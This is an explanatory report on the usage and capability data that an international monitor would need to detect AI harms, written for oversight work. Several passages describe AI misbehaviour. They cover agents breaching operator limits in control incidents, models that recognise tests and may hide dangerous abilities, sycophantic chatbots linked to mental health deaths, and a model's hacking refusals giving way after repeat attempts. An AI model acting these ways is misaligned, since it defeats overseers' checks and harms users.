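# What data an international monitor would need to detect emerging harms from deployed AI

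## What would an international monitor of AI do, and does one exist?

An international monitor of AI is an outside body that watches for harms from AI systems across companies and countries, much as drug regulators watch for side effects once a medicine is on sale. No such body has regular access to the companies' data. A United Nations panel writes scientific assessments, and a network of national institutes works on how to test models. In the autumn of 2026, governments and some companies made a series of promises to tell each other about serious incidents.

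More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). If chatbots set off a mental health crisis in one user out of 100,000, that would be 10,000 people among a billion users. A company with 50,000 customers would probably see no cases, and a hospital that saw one would have little reason to connect it with the others. A monitor that could combine figures from many companies might notice the pattern.

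Each of those crises would be an *incident*, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, though laws define narrower classes of incident. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A monitor hopes to find *signals* early. A signal is a pattern in data that suggests a new or growing harm and justifies investigation but does not prove a cause.

### Who holds the data

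An international monitor would work from *deployment telemetry*, the data that an AI system produces while it is in use, such as request counts, logs, safety flags and error records. In the ordinary course of business, different companies hold different parts of this data, and even a single request can leave records with more than one of them.

A student in Nairobi might open a study app at two in the morning and type that she cannot sleep and wants to give up her course. The firm behind the app, the *application provider*, knows her account, how often and at what hour she comes back, what she wrote last week, and perhaps her age. It also receives any complaint she makes. Before sending her message on, the app usually adds its own instructions and part of the earlier conversation, and it may remove her name.

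The message then reaches the *host*, the firm whose servers run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*. The host bills for inference, so it keeps good counts of how many requests each business customer sends, how long they are, and which version of the model they use. An automatic filter may flag the student's text as a possible mention of self-harm. But unless the app passes along some identifier, the host cannot tell whether two flagged messages came from the same student.

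The last party is the *developer*, the firm that trained the model. A developer that hosts its own model sees what any host sees. If a cloud company sells access to the model, the developer may get little more than billing totals. Contracts can further limit what is kept. Under *zero data retention*, a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs, so the student's words are gone after the reply, though the counts may remain. If the app runs an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may see none of its use. The United Nations panel points out that producers of such models cannot monitor their use or step in when someone misuses them.

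One company can fill all three roles and hold all the records. Even then, nobody in the chain learns what happened to the student the next morning, though her family, her university or a clinic might know. A monitor with every AI company's logs would therefore still have no record of the outcome.

A monitor would mostly want two broad kinds of data from companies. *Usage data* describe who uses an AI system, how much and for what, down to individual conversations if needed. *Capability data* describe what a model can do, as shown by tests, trials and observed use. They also cover models that a company has not released to the public.

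### Three test cases

The first example is psychological harm spread thinly over many users. The United Nations panel reports that sycophantic AI behaviour, in which a chatbot reinforces what a user already believes regardless of accuracy, has links to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Families and doctors notice such cases first, one at a time and usually without knowing of any others. The application provider could detect a rising rate before anyone else, because it holds the conversations and knows which ones belong to the same person. However, it would have to look for the increase, and finding one would be bad for its business.

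When criminals misuse AI, victims, banks and police see the crimes first and have to guess which tools were used. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Proving this would require logs from the company that served the model, but if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no company with those logs. In October 2026, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that his country and several others had asked the leading AI firms for more transparency, as AsiaOne reported in *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). They made the request to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door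 meeting, and it included faster reporting when someone uses AI to carry out a cyberattack, according to Ng (2026) in *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*.

The last case concerns *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A *control incident* happens when an agent, without any instruction to do so, takes significant actions that breach limits set by its operator. The company running the agent is best placed to notice, because it has the log of what the agent did and knows what it had permission to do. The owner of a website that the agent breaks into sees little beyond odd traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves announced in July 2026 that their models had acted on their own, and in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour along with a framework for tracking such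 cases, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

### Detecting, investigating and alerting

People who call for an "early warning system" tend to run together three jobs that need different data.

To detect a signal, a monitor needs simple figures from many companies, reported often and in the same format. It does not need names or the text of conversations. It also needs to know *exposure*, the amount of use against which it counts harms, measured for example in users, conversations or agent hours. If reports of AI-assisted fraud double in a year in which use of AI triples, the rate of reported fraud relative to use has fallen by a third, and a monitor that had only the reports would raise a false alarm.

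Investigation requires more detailed data about far fewer people. Investigators must read the conversations, find out which version of the model produced them and check what happened afterwards. At this stage, privacy law and trade secrets start to limit what they can see.

An alert needs almost no personal data. It has to describe what to look for and quickly reach someone with the power to act, through a channel that does not tip off the criminals. The main difficulty is that whoever holds the finding needs permission to pass it on to a rival company or a foreign government.

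| Test case | Data to detect it | Data to investigate it | Content of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse psychological harm | Weekly share of conversations that mention self-harm or show delusions, by age group and model version | Conversation histories of the people affected, alongside medical records | The model version and the behaviour at fault |
| Criminal misuse | Account bans by type of crime and language; fraud reports from banks and police | Prompts, payment details and network addresses of suspect accounts | Attack methods and account patterns that other hosts can search for |
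| Agents exceeding instructions | Breaches of limits per thousand hours of agent work, including those a safeguard stopped | The agent's full log, its instructions and the limits in force | The conditions that set off the behaviour and a way to test for it |

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models before release, and outside institutes also test some of them. If these tests were good enough, a monitor would have little to do.

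The United Nations panel gives several reasons to doubt the results of AI tests. Developers largely design the evaluation methods for their own products, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which can then no longer distinguish between very capable models. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so they might hide a dangerous ability, whether or not they were instructed to. Harder private tests would address the memorised answers and the near-perfect scores. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are a worse problem, because passing the test is then weak evidence that they will behave safely in use.

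A harm that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 has about a one in ten chance of appearing even once in a test of 10,000 conversations. A developer could simulate users and run millions of conversations, which would help find rare outputs. It would help much less with harms that depend on users' circumstances and behavior, such as those that develop over two months of nightly conversations with a lonely man, or when a gang learns something from every refusal. Agents make testing harder still, since customers connect them to tools and other agents that the developer never tried.

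Language is another gap. The panel notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable training data than in English. Its example of what a safeguard might miss is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile money platforms in local languages. A test team in San Francisco or London may not think of a scam that a bank in Nairobi would encounter within days.

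For these reasons the panel recommends continuous measurement, its term for tracking how a system behaves after release, with real users and real tasks. It names three sources of data: anonymised and aggregated usage patterns from developers, incident reports, and outcomes that users report themselves. Incident reporting has begun, through public databases and the first reporting laws. But the panel found no common standard for analysing usage patterns while protecting privacy, so even if two companies published their figures, the figures probably would not be comparable.

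Observing AI systems in use can reveal a problem only after something has happened. That is tolerable for harms that start small and grow, but less so for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time. Near misses help a little, because a monitor can learn from them without the damage having occurred. Testing before release remains the main defence against the worst cases, and a monitor would want those test results as well.

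### The UN panel and the network of institutes

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to a global AI monitor. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025 through resolution 79/325, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism mandated to make regular scientific assessments of AI's state, risks and capabilities. Its job is to document evidence, agreement and disagreement, and to stay "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". *AI explained*, from the United Nations in India, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

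A General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a private company to hand over logs, so the panel relies on what others publish or volunteer. It also reports slowly for a warning system. The preliminary report appeared in July 2026, and the next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*. The panel can publish shorter thematic briefs in between, but several waves of fraud could come and go in those ten months. These limits are reasonable for a scientific panel, but they mean it can identify which harms to monitor without being able to monitor them itself.

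The other existing body is a network of government institutes that study advanced AI, and China is not a member. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network once looked as if it might become a monitor. When governments agreed to form it at the Seoul summit in 2024, the UK government announced that its work would include monitoring specific "AI harms and safety incidents". The mission statement that followed had four priorities, which were research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Monitoring harms and incidents was not among them. The first two priorities appear in *The International Network of AI Safety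 Institutes*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and the other two in the European Commission's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document on best practice.

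Still, many of the people with the technical skills a monitor would need work at these institutes. The United Nations panel says most governments, including those in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A monitor that needed investigators would probably borrow them from the institutes. The network also includes the United States, which is not part of the agreements of autumn 2026.

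### What governments promised in autumn 2026

On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), "frontier" meaning the most capable models. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among the signatories that day. The signatories asked governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and asked companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Because such an institution would react to what models can do, it might not respond to a chatbot of modest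 ability that was making its users ill.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had signed, and he went further in October. On 12 October he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026). On 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted, he proposed a smaller and more practical step, a pilot for sharing incident reports across borders. AsiaOne reported that participants would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely.

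Under Wong's plan, the governments and businesses that use frontier models would report incidents. Wong observed that present knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers, while users run into serious failures and near misses, many of which nobody is currently required to report. Reports from users would give a monitor a source that the developers do not control. They would not include exposure figures, so the pilot could show that a failure exists but not how common it is. Participation would be voluntary and any exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway later said that expert-level talks would follow, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

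The Paris Declaration of 9 November is the only one of these texts that companies also signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, describes policymakers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Its more specific provisions are weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This sharing could be between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. Signatories also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which could lead to a body that organises the sharing.

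The Paris text therefore names criminal hacking and runaway agents, but it would cover psychological harm only under "precursor signals". The firmer promises concern capability data. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, and developers committed to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. Nobody promised to share usage data. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement for lacking effective enforcement.

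Nine states signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc notes. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, so Microsoft is the only one of the three largest cloud hosts that signed. The missing hosts matter about as much to a monitor as the missing developers, because the hosts hold the request counts.

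Britain's plan is the most recent and the least developed. Burnham said on 30 November that the United Kingdom would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office says one guardrail is that developers should share what they know of the dangers with governments and the public, and be "quick to report incidents". Another would let independent experts check that developers are managing those risks. The announcement doesn't set a deadline for reporting, define an incident, name who would receive reports or give terms for access to data. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may settle some of these points. The G20 has an advantage over the groups that met in September and November because both the United States and China are members.

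## Which usage data would show a harm while it is spreading?

No signatory of the autumn agreements promised usage data, so a monitor would have to decide what to request and from whom. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) offers a good starting list. It proposes that governments ask hosts for the size of the user base and the volume of inference, broken down by sector and region. Governments would ask application providers for the purpose of requests, how much applications use tools such as web browsers, and anonymised chat logs from users who consent. The list also includes counts of declined requests and closed accounts, and incident reports.

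Most of these items have a precedent elsewhere. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, already receives anonymised data from payment companies. But the list omits users' ages, the model version and the hours that agents work, all of which a monitor would need for the three test cases.

### Total use

Usage totals alone would rarely reveal a harm. A gang's thousand accounts would not stand out among a billion users, and a chatbot that slowly makes some people ill could gain customers as fast as a harmless one. A monitor still needs totals because every other figure has to be compared with the amount of use.

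Agents complicate the count, since one person can run dozens of them overnight. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. So a company can count agent hours, at least for its own staff. But a faster model can open more files and send more emails in an hour, so breaches per hour would rise even if each action were as safe as before. A monitor should therefore ask for the number of actions as well as the hours.

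Stein and colleagues also list the minutes per month that a host's service is down, as a guide to how much damage outages could do. For the three test cases, this figure is mainly useful for interpreting the others, because harm will seem to disappear on days when the service is down.

### Country, sector and purpose

A scam too small to notice in global totals, such as the mobile-money fraud in East Africa that worried the UN panel, might stand out in a table of use by language and purpose. The table could show, for example, that requests in Swahili for messages imitating payment notices had tripled in two weeks. Split by age, it might also show more teenagers turning to a chatbot for emotional support late at night. Neither pattern would prove harm, because a bank may be drafting real notices and the teenagers may be getting good advice. For agents, a breakdown by sector shows where a control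 incident would do the most damage, but not whether one has happened.

Companies already produce figures of this kind. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, relied on seven-day samples until its June report (Anthropic, 2026), which sampled some conversations every day. The new data are detailed enough to show that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. A one-week sample in May would have missed this surge. A new kind of scam would be harder to find because, unlike tax questions, it would not be common or already have a category.

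OpenAI publishes a similar series on ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, has figures up to September, broken down by topic, country, age and whether the use was for work. The figures exclude business accounts, which have a separate series, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ages are self-reported, so a 14-year-old who entered 19 is counted in the wrong group. OpenAI also leaves countries with too little data out of its ranking by use per person, which could hide a harm that starts in a small country.

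### Tools, permissions and logs

Like a chatbot with no tools, an agent can give bad advice, but it can also spend money if it has access to a bank account. Agents are spreading quickly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agents, released in September 2026, soon passed four million users. The paper argues that rules should measure risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, rather than by the computing power used to train the model.

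The US standards agency, NIST, lists several ways to classify an agent's tools, including by whether a tool can write as well as read, whether its actions are reversible, how much the agent can do without the user, and whether existing logs capture the effects. A monitor could use these classifications to count the agents with permission to make irreversible payments, which would indicate danger much better than a count of all agents.

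*How are AI Agents used?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied agents' tools without using private logs. It analysed 177,436 tools that developers had put in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read or help analyse data, while others act on the world by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Over the 16 months, the share of usage from tools that act rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of downloads.

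A regulator could repeat this exercise every month at little cost and track, for example, payment tools. This would show where control incidents could cause large financial losses, but not whether any had occurred, because download counts don't show what a tool has done, and a bank's in-house tools never appear in a public repository.

Application providers can see more. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with the AI browser Comet and its built-in agent. Most of the team work for Perplexity, which makes Comet. Their three main questions were who uses agents, how intensively and for what, and none of these was about harm. There is also little public information about safeguards. Researchers compiled the *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used systems, because there were no clear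 answers to basic questions such as where agents work and what guardrails they have.

To find a control incident, someone has to examine the *activity log*, the record of each step an agent took. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a hotel for under $200 and to ask before paying. The log would list the pages the agent opened, the forms it filled in and the payment it made. Paying without asking is a breach only because the user told the agent to ask, so whoever examines the log also needs the agent's instructions and permissions. The log should also include steps that a safeguard blocked, since those are near misses. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Because people cannot read it all, software would have to check the logs first and send a monitor only the number of breaches,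 by type and by hours worked.

The agent's log shows one side of an event, and the hotel website's records show the other. Stein and colleagues recommend that agents carry *identifiers*, markers that let a website recognize an agent and the developer accountable for it. If the agent attacks the site, the owner can contact the developer, and an investigator can match the site's records to the agent's log. Honest companies would benefit most, since a criminal can remove the marker.

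None of this would help much with psychological harm, where the damage usually happens in plain conversation.

### Flags, refusals and bans

Safety flags, refusals and account bans are more directly related to harm and are the obvious place to look for criminal misuse, but they are easy to misread. If bans for fraud double in a month, more criminals may be using the service, or the company may have hired more investigators. If refusals fall, users may be asking for fewer dangerous things, or a new model may be less strict. Stein and colleagues add that compulsory reporting could reward companies for detecting less, and that detailed figures could help attackers.

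A monitor would also want banned accounts grouped by network, so that it could count networks as well as accounts. Companies that want to copy a rival's model sometimes query it on a huge scale and train their own model on the answers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), they often do this through networks of fraudulent accounts. If a fraud gang worked the same way, one operation with 5,000 accounts would look like 5,000 criminals in a simple count of bans.

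For psychological harm, the most useful public figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to estimate how common those signs were in users' conversations. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

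OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. At the October rates, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning, and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The update gave no new rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the problem had grown or shrunk.

ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed a user who shows signs of distress. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway, and some may have received good advice. A monitor would also want to know how often the model responded badly. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced the share of responses that fell short of its standards. The reduction was 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the update, so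 an outsider cannot tell whether a 65% cut took bad responses from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

In OpenAI's published tests, the new model gave acceptable responses to 92% of mental health conversations, up from 27%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the scores do not measure how often the model responds acceptably in ordinary use. Acceptability is also partly a matter of opinion, and the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

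Rare conditions create a further difficulty, which OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis, and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the total falls by nearly a third, from about 1,630 to 1,130, even though just as many users show signs of psychosis. OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones for this sort of reason. A monitor could ask companies to run the old and new filters side by side for a few weeks after every change, so that it can distinguish a change in users from a change in the filter.

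The measured rate depends on the unit counted as much as on the filter. For the same period, OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania was 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. A weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same people appear each week or a new group does. If the group is new each week, far more people would be involved over a year.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, or roughly five, contained requests that broke the company's rules on election integrity. Chance alone could change that count to two or nine the next week. A monitor could therefore use a sample of this size to see that such requests were rare, but not to detect that they had doubled.

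### Reading conversations in bulk

Filters screen for harms that somebody has already thought of. To find others, a company has to examine conversations without deciding in advance what to look for, and there are far too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI to examine them. The example of the student in Nairobi can illustrate the system's five steps.

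1. Clio extracts attributes of each conversation, called *facets*. Software can count simple ones, such as the number of turns, while a language model writes others, such as a short summary of the topic. The student's might read "seeks support about insomnia and leaving university".
2. Another model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so one can treat them as neighbouring points on a map.
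3. An algorithm called *k-means* sorts the points into clusters. It picks a set number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description, leaving out private details.
5. Clio arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst might start at "emotional support" and work down to students who want to drop out.

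Analysts can colour the resulting map by safety score or by growth rate. Growth rate would be more useful to a monitor, because a small cluster that doubles every week deserves attention whatever its subject.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats, which they generated in several languages from a known set of topics. Clio identified the correct broad category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure what people mostly use a chatbot for, but weaker evidence that it would notice a new harm, because real conversations are messier and a new harm starts as something unusual within a broad category. They also say that the clustering can handle rare topics poorly and that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

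Clio found coordinated abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but they all came from an automated spam operation, which Anthropic banned. The same method might detect a fraud gang that splits its work into harmless-looking requests. For these safety investigations, Anthropic turned off some of Clio's privacy safeguards so that staff could trace clusters of similar conversations to accounts.

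Clio also exposed gaps in Anthropic's filters. The researchers had a model rate how worrying each conversation in a random sample was, then compared its ratings with the filters' flags. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation. A monitor that relied on flag counts alone would have undercounted both kinds of conversation.

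The published results came from a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. The study left out business accounts and all customers who reached Claude through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use a model. It would therefore have missed the student, who was using another company's app. Anthropic ran safety checks on some API traffic, though not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention, and it kept the results internal.

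Coverage has improved since then. In September 2025 Anthropic published its first analysis of how businesses use the API. In January 2026 it published a report on both Claude.ai and API transcripts, which added measures of how much autonomy users give Claude and how often Claude succeeds (Anthropic, 2026). The June figures also cover Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They still include only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, which excludes customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

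Outside researchers have been able to use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three research groups designed their own studies in the spring, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. This matters to a monitor because a company's own reports tend to cover the questions the company chose to study.

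OpenAI has a comparable system. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated pipeline that protected privacy. OpenAI later turned this kind of work into the Signals series, whose first data came from 100,000 conversations on consumer accounts, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's series measures shares of messages, while Anthropic's mostly measures shares of conversations, so a monitor could not add their figures together even if both companies defined "emotional support" the same way.

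Stein and Dunlop (2024) say in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of conversations would limit political freedom. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would keep the data most relevant to control incidents but lose most of the evidence on psychological harm.

### When no company has the logs

All these data miss open-weight models running on private computers. Stein and colleagues point out that when a company runs such a model on rented servers, the cloud firm can still measure the traffic, which partly closes the gap. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models running locally could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released something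 similar, no provider would have an account to ban or flags to count. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would include cloud hosts and application providers but still not people running models on their own laptops.

A monitor would have to rely on indirect evidence. Download counts are easy to collect and can show that a model is becoming popular, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million users. Hosting firms can report traffic for the models they serve, but if a customer rents a bare machine and installs the model itself, the firm may know only how many hours the machine ran.

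Surveys can reach people regardless of which model they use, and the US Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI. They are best suited to detecting psychological harm, because they can cover sleep, mood and friendships, which usage logs don't contain. They are less useful for detecting crime, because criminals are unlikely to take part. A company can also link survey answers to usage, as Anthropic did for about 9,700 people in its June report. Only 12% of that group were women, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. A survey of distress with the same cutoff would miss people who quit after a few upsetting conversations.

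Researchers can also ask users to donate their chats. Donated conversations contain detail that totals lack, but people who know that strangers will read their messages may withhold the worst ones. The samples are also unusual in other ways. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of donated chats, contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, while another public collection had more users testing what a model would do.

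Reports from victims do not depend on anyone's logs, so they may be the only evidence of crimes committed with a privately run model. But such reports can be slow. OpenAI mentioned in its February update that a California court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT and that lawyers planned to file more. A monitor that waited for court papers would learn about a harm long after it had spread.

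### A minimum set of fields

A monitor could cover the three test cases with the fields below. Fraud and agent failures can spread within days, so the monitor needs daily figures for them, while weekly figures should be enough for distress. Companies should split every count by country and model version, and by age group where they know it.

| Usage field | Who holds it | How often | Main purpose |
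|---|---|---|---|
| Active users, conversations, requests and outages | Application providers for users and conversations; hosts for requests and outages | Weekly | Exposure for all three test cases |
| Use by language, sector and purpose | Application providers; hosts for business customers | Weekly | Psychological harm and local scams |
| Agent hours and actions, by type of tool and permission | The company running the agent | Daily | Exposure for control incidents |
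| Breaches of limits, including blocked attempts | The company running the agent | Daily | Control incidents |
| Account bans by type of crime, with the number of linked networks | Application providers and hosts | Daily | Criminal misuse |
| Share of users showing signs of distress, and share of bad responses to them | Application providers | Weekly | Psychological harm |
| Refusals and safety flags by type, with the filter version | Whoever runs the filter | Weekly; daily for crime | Criminal misuse and psychological harm |
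| Error rates of filters, from a sample that people have checked | Whoever runs the filter | Monthly, and after every change | Telling real changes from changes in measurement |
| Fastest-growing clusters of conversations | Application providers, or hosts that keep conversations | Weekly | Harms that nobody has defined yet |
| Downloads and hosted traffic of open-weight models | Model repositories and cloud hosts | Monthly | Rough exposure where logs are missing |
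| User surveys | Statistical offices and researchers | Every three months | Psychological harm, whatever the model |
| Reports from victims | Clinics, banks, police and website owners | As they arrive | Outcomes that no AI company can see |

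## Which capability data would warn of harms before they appear?

Data on what a model can do may give a warning before usage data show any harm. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing. A monitor that heard of such a jump in advance could ask hosts for more than their usual totals, such as which accounts were probing other people's software and how quickly attacks followed the announcement of each new flaw.

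Smaller changes in capability can also affect which data a monitor should watch. Once a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the number of people who return to it every night becomes more informative, because a false belief can build up over weeks. If agents can work alone for twelve hours instead of one, the monitor should count breaches during long tasks separately, since a person is less likely to be watching.

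### What to ask for

| Capability field | What it should include | Who holds it | When to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores, exact model version, number of attempts, computing budget and tools allowed | Developers and government institutes | Before release and after each major change |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusals in force, and how often each fails under attack | Developers, hosts and application providers, each for their own | With test results, and whenever a safeguard changes |
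| Changes after release | Further training, new standing instructions, added memory, with dates | Whoever made the change | Within days |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can read, alter or buy | Application providers | Monthly |
| Practical help | Trials of people working with and without the model | Researchers and developers | When a trial ends |
| Signs of test recognition | Share of test runs in which the model appeared to know it was in a test | Developers and institutes | With every set of results |
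| Internal models | Date of first use, purposes, agent hours, permissions, share of work that anyone checks | Developers | Monthly |
| Catch-up date | First cheap or open-weight model to match each dangerous ability | Institutes | After each notable release |

Capability scores are hard to interpret without the test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds in 40% of single attempts would succeed 78% of the time if allowed three independent attempts. Repeated attempts also matter for safeguards. If a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred, someone who rephrases a request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, again assuming independence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but a small number of repeat attempts was enough to get past the refusals. Developers should therefore report how well a safeguard holds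 up against a persistent attacker as well as its failure rate per request.

A *model registry*, an official database of models, could hold much of this. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep one and that developers register a model before they deploy it publicly. An entry would cover the model's size, its training data, the computing power used in each stage of training, test results, and whether the weights are open. Businesses would have to check that a frontier model was registered before using it, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply.

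Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. That is too slow for a hosted model, which its developer can retrain or give new instructions at any time. To save work, McKernon and colleagues would also let developers maintain information on only the most capable models in a family. This makes sense for hacking, but psychological harm could easily start with a smaller, cheaper model, which may well be the one most people talk to about their marriages.

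A registry also has to identify each model precisely. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one parameter changes, so two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same model. A hosted service also includes standing instructions, filters and tools. It would need a new version number whenever the developer changed any of these, because the change could explain a rise in complaints.

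### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A registry that recorded only the number of parameters would have shown almost no difference between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released about three months apart. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the open-weight K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more *post-training*, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% of tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

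The score would have been higher still if Moonshot had not intervened. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model it meant to release alongside a version trained with the security material and tasks left in. Each test problem gave the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the security material and tasks solved 90.5% of the problems.

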